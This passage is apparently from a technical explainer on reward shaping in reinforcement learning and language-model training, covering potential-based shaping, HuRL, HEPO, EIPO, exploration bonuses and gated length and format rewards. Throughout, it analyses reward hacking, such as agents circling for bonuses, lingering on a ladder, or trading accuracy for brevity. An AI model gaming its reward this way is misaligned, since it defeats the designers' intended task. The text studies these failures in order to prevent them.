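The potential must be set to zero wherever a rollout stops, even if it stops only because of a time limit. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 100 steps, failing to do this adds 0.37 times the final state's potential to the discounted return of a rollout that reaches the limit. The same state can keep its usual potential in rollouts that continue past it.

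A constant bonus of c per step is the shaping reward for a constant potential of −c/(1 − γ), so it doesn't change the best policy in an endless task. In a task that ends at the goal, however, the final potential isn't zero, and the bonus rewards the policy for putting off reaching the goal.

Designers may also want to change the potential during training, for instance because a network is still learning it. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee can still hold in this case. Grześ describes the conditions as rather mild. The main one, which can be seen in the sum above, is that a policy must gain the same amount on arriving in a state as it loses on leaving. If the program uses the potential's old value on arrival and a new value on leaving, the two terms no longer cancel.

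Finally, a fixed potential is equivalent to a different starting guess, as Wiewiora showed in 2003. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step it corrects the estimate by a fraction of the error r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a). Suppose one learner trains on the shaped reward with its estimates starting at zero, while another trains on the plain task reward with its estimates starting at Φ(s). If both see the same experience, their errors are equal:

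r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) = r + γ max [Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

The gap between their estimates therefore stays at Φ(s) throughout. Since the gap is the same for every action in s, both learners agree on which action looks best. A potential is thus a first guess at the value of each state, which the learner then corrects. The ideal guess is V*(s), the return that the best policy gets from s. With this potential, the best action in each state has an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the learner can find the best action by looking only one step ahead.

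The equivalence also suggests why shaping sometimes has little effect. Shaping lowers both an action's expected return and the policy's average return from state s by Φ(s), so the action's exact advantage doesn't change. A policy-gradient algorithm such as PPO can benefit only if shaping improves its noisy estimates of the advantage.

Exploration bonuses can also be converted into a potential-based form, as Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) show in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*. In two small grid worlds, the conversion kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and could also speed up training.

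### Paying for a means instead of for progress

Potential-based shaping pays a policy for getting to a better state. Many hand-written and learned rewards pay it for being there. Marklund and colleagues show how much damage this can do with an environment of three states, where the agent can move or stay:

| State | Task reward per step | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
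| Common state | 0 | Reaches the instrumental goal with probability ε | Remains |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Reaches the terminal goal | Remains |
| Terminal goal | M | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

The instrumental goal has value only as a means to the terminal goal. Marklund and colleagues judge policies by their average reward per step. The best policy always moves and earns ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε), which is about 0.97 for ε = 0.01 and M = 100. The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning −1 on every step.

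Suppose that a proxy reward agrees with the task reward everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it is 5, a twentieth of M. A policy that stays there earns a proxy reward of 5 per step, whereas one that always moves earns only 1.03, so the worst policy under the task reward becomes the best under the proxy. Any proxy reward above about 0.99 at the instrumental goal would have the same effect. The agent can spend at most 1% of its steps at the terminal goal, so the reward of 100 there adds only about 1 to the average, while the agent can spend nearly all of its time at the instrumental goal.

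Their theorem covers any proxy that mixes the task reward with the value of each state. V*(s) here is how much extra reward the best policy collects by starting in s, measured against its long-run average. A proxy r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β if, after rescaling it and adding a constant,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*

The theorem holds for any minimum degree of conflation β above zero. If M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that is best under the proxy earns −1, the worst possible result. To prove this, Marklund and colleagues show that staying at the instrumental goal earns more proxy reward than either staying in the common state or always moving. It is sufficient that ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β², but these bounds are stricter than necessary. With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, both comparisons already hold once β is slightly above 0.02, when the proxy is nearly 98% task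 reward.

The same values would do no harm if used as a potential. With average rewards there is no discount, so the shaping reward for staying at the instrumental goal is V* minus itself, or zero, and staying there still earns −1 per step. The policy gains shaping reward when it moves to a better state and loses the same amount when it returns to the common state. Designers of step scores for language models also have to choose between rewarding a promising position and rewarding an improvement.

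Designers often deliberately reward means to an end, but a learned reward can do this unintentionally. People who compare two short clips of behaviour tend to consider what each clip leads to, while the standard fitting method assumes they judge only the rewards inside the clips. Marklund and colleagues consider the case where people compare single steps from the same state and the comparisons link all the states. With unlimited data, the standard method then learns V* plus a constant, which means β = 1. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, this makes the worst policy optimal for any M above about 1.01. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value instead.

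A real case comes from the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent has to climb a ladder to get a key. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent with a learned reward stayed at the top rung indefinitely. It could keep collecting reward on the ladder, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game and the reward.

Marklund and colleagues expect trouble when rewarding states are hard to revisit and an agent can linger in promising but unrewarding ones. But their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they admit that most learned rewards are not exact mixtures of r and V*.

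A reward based on the advantage would avoid the problem in principle, because the optimal advantage is the expected task reward shaped with V*. But in experiments by Knox and colleagues, agents trained on an approximation of the optimal advantage did poorly. Shaping is safe because the added terms cancel exactly, and errors in a reward learned by a network can easily break that cancellation.

### When guidance also speeds learning

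Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged doesn't necessarily help training find it sooner. In an algorithm called R-max, it can have no effect at all. R-max learns a model of its environment and assumes that any action it hasn't tried often enough leads to a state of the highest possible value, so it tries those actions. Grześ points out that these unknown states act as terminal states when R-max plans. If the designer gives them a potential of zero, even an excellent potential doesn't change how R-max explores. For shaping to help, the designer has to give unknown states different potentials, with higher ones for more promising states. Grześ proves that if these potentials aren't negative, R-max stays optimistic about unknown states, which its guarantee of efficient learning requires.

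Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, get the speed-up by shortening how far ahead the policy has to look. Their method, HuRL, takes a guess Φ(s) at the best return from each state and trains on a modified reward with a smaller discount factor:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1 − λ)γ E[Φ(s′)]

γ̃ = λγ

When λ = 1, this is the original task. When λ = 0, the policy only has to choose the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and the future reward estimated by Φ. For values in between, it learns about the near future from experience and relies on Φ for the rest. Apart from a potential-based term, this is the same as training on r + F with the discount factor λγ, so the shorter horizon is the new part. λ rises towards 1 during training, which gradually removes the guidance from Φ.

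A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps, and λ = 0.95 cuts that to about 17. According to Cheng and colleagues, the data that reinforcement learning needs grows at least with the square of the horizon. The shorter horizon would cut the data needed by a factor of about 35.

The drawback is that mistakes in Φ now affect which policy is best. Cheng and colleagues split the policy's shortfall from the best possible return into regret and bias. Regret comes from solving the modified task imperfectly, and with limited data it is easier to reduce when the horizon is short. Bias comes from solving the modified task instead of the real one. It disappears when λ = 1 or when Φ equals V*, and adding a constant to Φ doesn't affect it. If Φ is within some error of V* everywhere, apart from a constant, the bias is at most (1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)² times that error. With γ = 0.99 and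 λ = 0.95, this factor is about 35, so in the worst case a small error in Φ can reduce the return substantially.

This bound treats all errors alike, but guesses that are too high do a particular kind of damage, because they attract the policy to states with nothing to offer. Cheng and colleagues therefore define a guess as improvable if, in every state,

max over a of [r(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)]] ≥ Φ(s)

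A guess Φ is improvable if, in every state, some action's reward plus the discounted guess for the next state is at least the current guess. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and Φ gives 50 to a dead end where the agent can only stay and earn nothing. Staying is worth 0.99 × 50 = 49.5, less than 50, so Φ is not improvable. An improvable guess never exceeds V*, and the bias then depends only on how far the guess falls short of V* along the best policy's path. Search algorithms such as A* instead need guesses that never underestimate the value.

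The return of any actual policy is an improvable guess, but it isn't always useful. In a row of ten states, Cheng and colleagues compared guesses from a random policy and a short-sighted one. The random policy earned less from the starting state, but its values rose and fell in the same places as V*, and HuRL found the best policy with λ at 0.5 or lower. With the short-sighted policy's values, HuRL failed at λ = 0.5 and succeeded only as λ approached 1. Besides checking that a guess is improvable, a designer therefore needs to check that it increases along the route to the goal.

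In simulated robot tasks, Cheng and colleagues tested HuRL on top of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, with 30 runs per method. On a reaching task with sparse rewards, HuRL used a guess based on the distance to the target and learned much faster than SAC alone, which struggled. On four tasks with dense rewards, HuRL used a guess learned from earlier data. It was again faster, though only slightly on one task. On another, it may have settled on a worse policy. HuRL had two extra settings to tune for each task, which probably gave it some advantage.

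SAC performed worse with potential-based shaping than with the original reward. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because shaping changes the scale of the rewards, to which SAC is sensitive, and doesn't let the algorithm use a shorter horizon. Lee and colleagues likewise found that invariance alone didn't improve robot training. On one of the dense tasks, HuRL's performance fell when λ was fixed above 0.98, which supports the idea that much of its gain came from the shorter horizon.

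### Potentials and rewards from language models

Writing good potentials by hand takes expertise, so researchers have started to get them from models. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) give a vision-language model two pictures of a robot's surroundings and a short description of the goal, then ask which picture is closer to the goal. They train a network on the answers to score each picture, and use the score as the potential.

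They keep the potential between 0 and 0.9 and set it to zero in terminal states. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, so the step into the goal still has a positive reward after the previous state's potential is subtracted. Each time the network changes, they recompute the shaping rewards for all stored experience so that old and new potentials never mix.

Müller and Kudenko tested this on seven robot-arm tasks. For comparison, they added the same kind of learned score to the task reward without turning it into a potential.

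| Task | Correct labels | Score as a potential | Score added directly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microwave | 75.3% | Faster than task reward alone | Similar to the potential |
| Top burner | 70.2% | Faster | Interfered with learning |
| Light switch | 60.4% | Faster | Interfered with learning |
| Button press | 59.4% | Faster, and better than a hand-written dense reward | Interfered with learning |
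| Window | 54.7% | Faster | Similar to the potential |
| Door | 48.5% | Slightly better | Worse than task reward alone |
| Drawer | 47.7% | Slightly better | Worse than task reward alone |

Always choosing the same side would be right 49.5% of the time, so the labels for the door and the drawer were no better than chance. On the button, window, door and drawer tasks, the model also chose the second picture at least 80% of the time, whatever order the pictures were in. When the score was used as a potential, the policy never did worse than with the task reward alone. When the score was added directly to the reward, it hurt performance on the top burner, where 70% of the labels were correct, but not on the window, where 55% were. A designer therefore can't judge from label accuracy alone whether a learned score is safe to use as a reward.

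Müller and Kudenko also replaced the model with a program that gave correct labels at a chosen rate. When more than half the labels were wrong, the policy tended to learn more slowly at first than with the task reward alone. But even with every label wrong, it learned the door task and eventually did better than the policy without shaping. A potential that points away from the goal can't supply useful knowledge, so some of the benefit probably comes from the extra exploration that any shaping causes. The main comparison also had only five runs per method, and many runs without shaping never found the goal.

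Other researchers ask a language model to write the reward as code, usually without the potential form that guarantees the best policy stays unchanged. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write bonuses for small grid worlds. In one, DoorKey, an agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. One program gave a bonus of 0.02 for every forward step. With γ = 0.99, an endless stream of these bonuses is worth up to 2, while the environment's reward for reaching the goal is at most 1. The agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time.

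To catch such failures, Wang and colleagues train briefly on each reward and send the results back to the model with a diagnosis, such as high reward with little success. The model gets up to three chances to revise its code. These are the average success rates over ten runs on four of their nine grid worlds:

| Task | No shaping | One attempt | With revisions | Written by a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
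| DoorKey, 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Revision helped most on tasks with a clear sequence of steps. On LavaGap and FourRooms, the agent did best with no bonus, which is a reason to always include a run without one for comparison.

The diagnosis may have contributed less than it appears from these numbers, because the revised version's prompt also listed common failures. When Wang and colleagues kept the list but removed the specific diagnoses, the success rate was still 87.6% on DoorKey and 70.7% on KeyCorridor. Without either the list or the diagnoses, the rates were 68.6% and 11.5%. In a stricter comparison, they gave the same guidance to the one-attempt and revised versions, using three language models on two tasks. None of the six differences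 was statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests.

The value of a generated reward also depends on how good the policy already is. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) copies a partly trained policy, trains each copy briefly on a different candidate reward and compares how well the copies perform the task. In a cabinet-opening task with a robot arm, the reward rankings were unreliable while the policy was weak. Later in training, a reward closer to the task became more useful than the dense reward that had helped at the start.

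The reward therefore has to change during training, and potential-based shaping might smooth the switch. Wu and colleagues tried this, using the value estimates the policy had learned under the old reward as the potential for the new one. Averaged over eight runs, which varied a lot, the success score at the end of training was 0.036 with shaping, 0.163 with an abrupt switch at the same point, and 0.022 with the later reward used from the start. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the potential leaves the best policy under the new reward unchanged. But value estimates from a partly trained policy are a poor first guess, and the learner has to spend time correcting them.

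## Combining a heuristic with the task reward during training

Few heuristic rewards have the exact form that shaping requires. Designers more often add the heuristic to the task reward and train on J + λH, where the weight λ determines which policy is best. In the made-up boat race from the first section, circling scores higher than racing once λ is above about 0.03. If the course takes 300 steps to finish instead of 100, that limit drops to about 0.0006 because discounting shrinks the reward for finishing. A weight that is safe on the short course can therefore make circling the best policy on the long one.

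A very small λ doesn't always work either. It is enough while the policy earns no task reward, since the heuristic then provides the whole update. But once the policy succeeds occasionally, noise in the task reward can be large enough to hide the effect of a weak heuristic.

In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) looked for a good weight λ for a novelty bonus on a set of Atari games, but no single value consistently improved results. Making the bonus about as large as the game's reward helped considerably in James Bond but hurt in Yars' Revenge. Researchers regard James Bond as an easy game to explore, yet a larger bonus worked better there than a small one, so a designer could not have guessed the right weight from the type of game.

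### Letting the task return set the weight

Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization (HEPO), the method that Lee and colleagues propose, adjusts the weight during training. It trains a second policy, π_H, on the heuristic reward alone and uses it as a benchmark:

maximise J(π) + H(π) subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

The policy can collect as much heuristic reward as it likes, provided it does at least as well at the task as a policy trained only on the heuristic. To enforce this, HEPO adds a penalty with a multiplier α ≥ 0:

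L(π, α) = J(π) + H(π) + α[J(π) − J(π_H)]

For a fixed α, the policy simply trains on the reward (1 + α)r + h. After each round, α changes in proportion to the gap in task return:

α ← α − η[J(π) − J(π_H)]

α rises when π is worse at the task than π_H, giving the task reward more weight, and falls when π is better, though never below zero. Training on (1 + α)J + H is equivalent to using J + λH with λ = 1/(1 + α), so α = 4 corresponds to λ = 0.2. Since α starts at zero, λ starts at 1, and HEPO never raises it above 1.

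In each round, HEPO collects half of its rollouts with π and half with π_H. Both policies then learn from all the rollouts, with a correction for how likely each policy was to take the recorded actions. HEPO needs no more rollouts than ordinary PPO, but it stores and trains two policies. It estimates the gap in task return between them from the advantages of each policy's actions, measured against the other policy's average return. These estimates are unstable, so Lee and colleagues use the median of the last eight.

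Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on the 29 robot tasks from the first section, with five runs per method. A random HEPO run had roughly a 62% chance of beating a random heuristic-only run on the same task. A plain sum of the two rewards did slightly worse than the heuristic alone, and potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward alone. The plain sum was at a disadvantage, though, because they chose its weight, λ = 1, on three tasks and used it on all 29. Tuning λ for each task would probably have narrowed the gap, but it would have required the search that HEPO is meant to avoid.

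A second experiment used less polished heuristics. Twelve graduate students each had a short time to write a reward function for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. Half tested their drafts with HEPO and half with PPO. Lee and colleagues then trained policies on all twelve final versions. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the benchmark's own heuristic scores 1.

| Method | Average score (middle half of runs) | Probability of beating heuristic-only training |
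| --- | --- | --- |
| HEPO | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Heuristic only | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Heuristic-guided RL (HuRL) | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.00 | 0.22 |

HEPO was clearly ahead on nine of the twelve reward functions. Some of the students' functions resembled the benchmark's but had different weights, such as 1 instead of 7.5 on the movement penalty. Two had the wrong sign on the distance term, so they rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet.

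This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the constraint. HEPO also trains on the task reward, which heuristic-only training doesn't use, and the table has no results for training on a plain sum of the two rewards. Some of the improvement from 0.44 to 0.94 may come from adding the task reward r.

### What the constraint protects

The worse the heuristic policy π_H performs at the task, the weaker HEPO's constraint is. In the boat race, π_H learns to circle and has a task return of zero. Every policy then satisfies the constraint, so α stays at zero and HEPO maximises J + H. Circling scores 6.0 under that objective and racing scores 1.9, so HEPO would also favour circling.

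Consistent with this dependence, HEPO's average score in the student experiment had a correlation of 0.9 with that of heuristic-only training across the twelve reward functions. In the abstract of the 2024 conference version, Lee and colleagues say that HEPO consistently outperforms the heuristic policy, whatever the quality of the heuristic. But a policy can do that and still perform poorly if the heuristic policy earns almost no task reward.

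The benchmark can also get worse during training. HEPO compares π with the current π_H, which is trained on the heuristic alone and may improve at the task for a while and then decline, as in the three-answer example. This decline would loosen the constraint on π. Comparing π with the best heuristic policy so far would avoid this, as long as the designer can measure J accurately enough to identify that policy.

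### Was shaping given a fair trial?

Lee and colleagues use their results to argue for policy improvement over policy invariance. Invariance, the guarantee behind potential-based shaping, matters if training gets close to the best policy. Improvement means that the policy at the end of a limited run is better than it would have been without the heuristic. The distinction is useful, and a designer with a fixed training budget usually cares more about improvement. But they go too far in concluding that the invariance guarantee rarely holds in practice, because a poor result after limited training doesn't contradict that guarantee.

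The test was also unfavourable to shaping, because it used the heuristic reward itself as the potential:

r + γh(t + 1) − h(t)

A potential should measure how promising a state is, but h is a reward for a single step. In the Ant task, where a four-legged robot has to run, h already includes the change in a potential based on progress. Using h as the potential takes the difference again, which rewards the robot for speeding up instead of for making progress. At a steady speed, the two progress terms nearly cancel. The original progress potential would have been a fairer choice. The heuristic also includes penalties for energy use that depend on the robot's actions, whereas the theorem covers potentials that depend only on the state.

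HuRL was at a similar disadvantage, because Lee and colleagues gave it the one-step heuristic instead of an estimate of the total future reward. The zeros in the table therefore show that h makes a bad potential and a bad value estimate, but not how well either method would do with a suitable function.

HEPO is not guaranteed to converge to the best policy for the task, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Even a perfect solution to its constrained problem might not be the best policy, because the objective still includes H. Suppose a humanoid robot earns a heuristic reward for walking like a person, but the fastest gait looks nothing like a person's. HEPO could settle on any gait at least as fast as the heuristic policy's, and might give up speed to look more human. A designer who needs the last few percent of task performance would probably do better to finish by training on r alone.

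### Exploration bonuses and a task-only benchmark

Chen and colleagues designed HEPO's predecessor, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), for exploration bonuses. Unlike HEPO, EIPO uses a policy trained only on the task reward as its benchmark, and it requires the policy it trains to do as well at the task. If the benchmark policy is optimal, any policy that meets this requirement is also optimal.

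This would help in the boat race if the task-only policy learned to finish. Circling would then violate the constraint, and α would keep rising until racing became the better policy, at about α = 31. But if the task reward is too sparse to learn from, the task-only policy earns almost nothing and the constraint has no effect. When Lee and colleagues gave HEPO a task-only benchmark on three robot tasks, it performed notably worse, sometimes below heuristic-only training. The benchmark should therefore be whichever policy is likely to do better at the task. Using both would give the stronger constraint but require training a third policy.

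Chen and colleagues mainly tested EIPO with random network distillation (RND), a bonus based on one network's error in predicting the output of another, fixed network. The error is large in unfamiliar situations and shrinks as the agent revisits them. In one small world, the goal was at the top of the map, and a corridor at the bottom contained dots that moved to new places in every run. Because the dots were always somewhat novel, an agent trained with a fixed bonus kept exploring the corridor and did worse than an agent trained without a bonus. An agent trained with EIPO did better than both. Its α fell while the agent was searching, levelled off when the agent found the goal, and then rose.

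Across 61 Atari games, adding the bonus at a fixed weight had a 49% probability of beating training on the game score alone, while EIPO had a 65% probability. EIPO also had a 59% probability of beating a bonus that faded on a fixed schedule. In most games α rose over training, which amounts to fading the bonus, but in some it fell. In Carnival, for example, the score jumped near the end just as α decreased, and a schedule that only fades the bonus could not have reproduced that decrease.

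EIPO's settings may not transfer to other bonuses, since the gains were less consistent when Chen and colleagues used the same settings with another curiosity bonus. HEPO also did better than EIPO on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the hardest of the Atari games that Lee and colleagues discuss. HEPO reached a score there similar to that of PPO with the same bonus, using a fifth of the frames.

### The noisy TV

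An exploration bonus normally fades as places become familiar. It doesn't fade in front of a source of randomness, such as the first section's television with a remote, because even a perfect prediction model makes errors there.

Burda and colleagues tested combining a curiosity bonus with the task reward in a maze of nine rooms, where the only task reward was at the goal. An agent trained on the task reward alone never found the goal, while agents that also received the bonus usually learned to reach it every time. Adding a television and an action that changed its channel slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

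*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to the earliest work on curiosity, by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991, which used prediction errors as rewards and soon had problems in random environments. A later method measures prediction error only on features of the world that the agent can affect. The agent then gets no reward for watching a television that changes on its own, but it can still get rewards by changing the channel with a remote control.

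Schmidhuber's own remedy was to reward the decrease in prediction error instead of the error. An agent watching random channels then gets no bonus, because its predictions don't improve. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* uses a version of this idea. In a test on handwritten digits with one predictable and one random transition, its bonus fell to zero for both after about 150 steps. An earlier noise-resistant method took about 400 steps, and until then gave a larger bonus for one kind of transition than the other.

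Standard exploration bonuses remain vulnerable to distraction by noise. In a noisy-TV test, *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) found that the success rate fell by about 11% for PPO with an RND bonus and by about 8% for a method that explores by pursuing a given goal. Their behaviour differed more, with the RND agent spending two to four times as long as the other agent in the room with the noise. A designer who monitors only the success rate could miss most of this distraction.

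### Bonuses for correct answers only

Training a second policy takes a lot of memory when the policy is a large language model, which Lee and colleagues list as a limitation of HEPO. People who train language models mostly use simpler methods. They give the heuristic bonus only for correct answers (gating), limit its size (capping) or reduce it over time (fading).

To compare gating with capping, suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the bonus is between 0 and b. Let J be a policy's success rate and J* the highest success rate any policy can reach. With capping alone, every answer can earn the bonus, and the policy with the highest total reward has a success rate of at least J* − b. With gating, only correct answers can earn the bonus, so every policy's total reward is between J and (1 + b)J, and the policy with the highest total reward has a success rate of at least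 J*/(1 + b).

With b = 0.1 and an easy question where J* is 0.9, the two limits are similar, at 0.80 and 0.82. On a hard question where J* is 0.05, the first limit is negative, so it guarantees nothing, while the second is 0.045. Gating therefore matters most on hard questions, where the policy can earn the bonus far more easily than the task reward.

These limits apply to the average reward, but GRPO also divides by each group's standard deviation, which can undo a cap on the bonus. Suppose eight answers to a question are all wrong, and one earns a bonus of 0.1. Its advantage is about 2.6, the same as a correct answer would get if the other seven were wrong. A smaller cap makes no difference, because the division rescales the rewards to the same spread. Gating prevents this when every answer is wrong, but not when every answer is correct. Skipping the division, as some versions of GRPO do,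 keeps the bonus small in both cases.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested gating directly in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*. They trained language models on maths with a bonus for answers that differed from the others in the group, either in wording or in the formulas used. Giving the bonus to all answers, or only to wrong ones, severely reduced accuracy. Answers also became much longer, because long answers could get a larger bonus. A length penalty stopped that growth, but accuracy stayed poor. Giving the bonus only to correct answers avoided both problems.

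In the full method, Hu and colleagues also cap the bonus and gradually reduce it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained this way averaged 42.3% to 43.1% accuracy on six maths benchmarks, depending on the diversity measure, compared with 40.7% for their GRPO baseline. On three benchmarks outside maths, it averaged 56.5% to 58.8%, compared with 55.2% for the baseline.

The method adds an ordinary bonus for diverse correct answers. The paper presents this bonus as potential-based shaping, which would leave the best policy unchanged. But the shaping theorem requires a final potential of zero, and the paper's shaping rewards sum to a total that still includes the diversity of the final answer. Gating and fading keep the bonus close to the task.

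Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, limit a curiosity bonus in proportion to the size of the task reward:

r + ω · min(|r|/κ, aB)

B measures how improbable the model found its own answer, a scales it, κ sets the cap, and the weight ω usually shrinks during training. If wrong answers earn 0, their cap is also 0, so they get no bonus. If they earn −1, an unusual wrong answer is penalized slightly less than a confident one, but its reward stays negative as long as ω is below κ. The method, which also includes a version for PPO, improved results on AIME, a mathematics competition, by about three points over standard training. Dai and colleagues first tried counting how often similar answers had occurred, but their similarity measure put most answers in the same few groups.

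Novelty can also be measured against a fixed model, so that the standard doesn't shift as the policy changes. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) gives a reward, weighted at 0.1, to correct answers whose reasoning is improbable under a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. In small pilot experiments, alternatives that added the policy's entropy (its randomness) to the advantage performed worse than the baseline.

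Some tasks may not need an exploration bonus. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents to answer questions by searching for information, and those trained with the task reward alone solved more new problems than those that also received a bonus. The base model already tried 40 to 45 different sequences of searches per problem, which left little for a bonus to add. But the run with the bonus stopped at 700 of 1,000 steps, so the comparison is only tentative.

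*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) alternates rounds of exploration with rounds of optimisation instead of permanently combining the heuristic with the task reward. With the same amount of computation for reinforcement learning, this method outperformed all the baselines, including the usual approach of adding a novelty bonus throughout training (λ = 0.5).

### Format and length rewards

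A format reward encourages answers that a program can read, such as ones with the final result in a box. It often helps early in training, because a checker can't mark an answer correct if it can't find it. Once every answer in a group has the right format, they all earn the same format reward, so it no longer affects the advantages. Length rewards have no such stopping point, because a policy can nearly always write a shorter answer.

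Easy formatting tasks can still lower a model's accuracy on other tasks if they dominate the training set. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) reports this in Vollmer's 10-billion-parameter language model, Logos. In one stage of reinforcement learning, 75% of the questions tested formatting, instruction following or tool calls, 25% were maths and none were science. Training also tightened the limit on answer length. The score on an instruction-following test rose from 71% to 84%, but accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 52% to 43%, with answers about a fifth as long. Vollmer concludes that the model learned to answer briefly on tasks that a short checklist can solve, then did the same on science questions. This is plausible, but no comparison run used a different mix of questions.

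Gating a length reward on correctness again seems to help. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared giving a length reward only to correct answers with giving it to all answers. The gated version produced shorter and more accurate answers. When wrong answers could also earn the length reward, a short wrong answer and a long correct one earned similar rewards, which weakened the incentive to shorten correct answers.

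But gating doesn't stop a policy from giving up accuracy for brevity. Suppose a short correct answer earns 1, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a wrong answer earns 0. A method that gives short answers and is right half the time earns 0.50 on average, while a method that gives long answers and is right 80% of the time earns 0.40. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply mixing a length penalty with the correctness reward often makes performance worse.

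Vollmer identified another problem with a reward of this kind. Within a group, a correct answer earned 1 if it was no longer than the median correct answer and 0.5 if it was longer. Wrong answers earned 0. The advantage was the reward minus the group's average, apart from a scale factor. For groups of 16, this gives:

| Correct answers | Advantage of a short correct answer | Advantage of a long correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
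| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | +0.63 | +0.13 | −0.38 |
| 12 | +0.44 | −0.06 | −0.56 |
| 16 | +0.25 | −0.25 | none |

Vollmer proves that long correct answers get a negative advantage once more than two thirds of the answers in a group are correct. In a training run on maths and science, accuracy on the science questions rose from 36% to 44% and then fell to 34% as more groups passed that threshold. On a maths competition, accuracy rose from 12% to 42% and then fell to 24%.

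Advantages within a group average zero, so when every answer is correct, any preference for short ones must give some longer ones a negative advantage. This isn't necessarily a mistake, but it is risky because the update also affects other questions, including hard ones that need long reasoning. Vollmer's fix replaces negative advantages of correct answers with zero. Three later training runs used it, but Vollmer didn't repeat the run that had declined, so there is no direct evidence that the fix would have prevented the decline.

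Other designs also move the threshold, even where that wasn't their purpose. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) centres the length term so that it averages zero over the correct answers, so a group's total reward can rise only through accuracy. If Vollmer's rewards of 1 and 0.5 became 1.25 and 0.75, the threshold would rise from 67% to 75%. *GRPO-LEAD* (2025) gives wrong answers −1 instead of 0. On its own this changes nothing under GRPO, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. When there is also a length reward, doubling the gap between correct and wrong answers roughly halves the relative weight of length. In Vollmer's scheme this would raise the threshold to 86%.

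It also makes sense to adapt the length reward to the question. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) increases the length penalty with the number of correct answers in the group, so the penalty is largest on easy questions. Song and Zheng, covered in the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), reward unused length only when every answer in the group is correct.

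*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) goes further by adding the answer's length, as a fraction of the maximum, to the reward on questions where longer reasoning improves accuracy. It subtracts the same amount where short reasoning does better, and leaves length out where there is no difference. The paper describes correctness as the main part of the reward, but the length term can be as large as 1, the same as the reward for being correct. On a question where short reasoning does better, a correct answer of maximum length earns 0, about the same as a very short wrong one. A smaller weight on length would keep a clear gap between them.

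## Scoring the steps of a language model's reasoning

A correctness reward gives a whole solution one number. If nine steps are sound and the tenth contains a mistake, GRPO applies the same negative advantage to all ten, making the sound steps less likely too. A process reward model is meant to locate the mistake. This network, usually a fine-tuned language model, reads the question and the solution so far and scores the latest step.

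Some process reward models estimate whether a step is correct, while others estimate the chance that the solution will reach the right answer. For the first kind, people label individual steps, as they did for PRM800K, a dataset that Lightman and colleagues built in 2023. For the second, a program can make the labels by having a language model finish the solution many times from the same step. If six of eight continuations reach the right answer, the label is 0.75. This is cheaper than human labeling, but *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), cites evidence that it often produces worse labels.

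Step scores are appealing as a heuristic reward because they arrive throughout a solution and concern the reasoning itself. They also work well for picking the best of several finished answers. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) used a step scorer to choose among 1,024 answers to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems. The chosen answers were correct 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the most common answer and 42.4% for a single attempt. But a scorer that ranks existing answers well can still fail in training, where the policy learns to write new answers that the scorer rates highly.

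### What happens when the scores are added up

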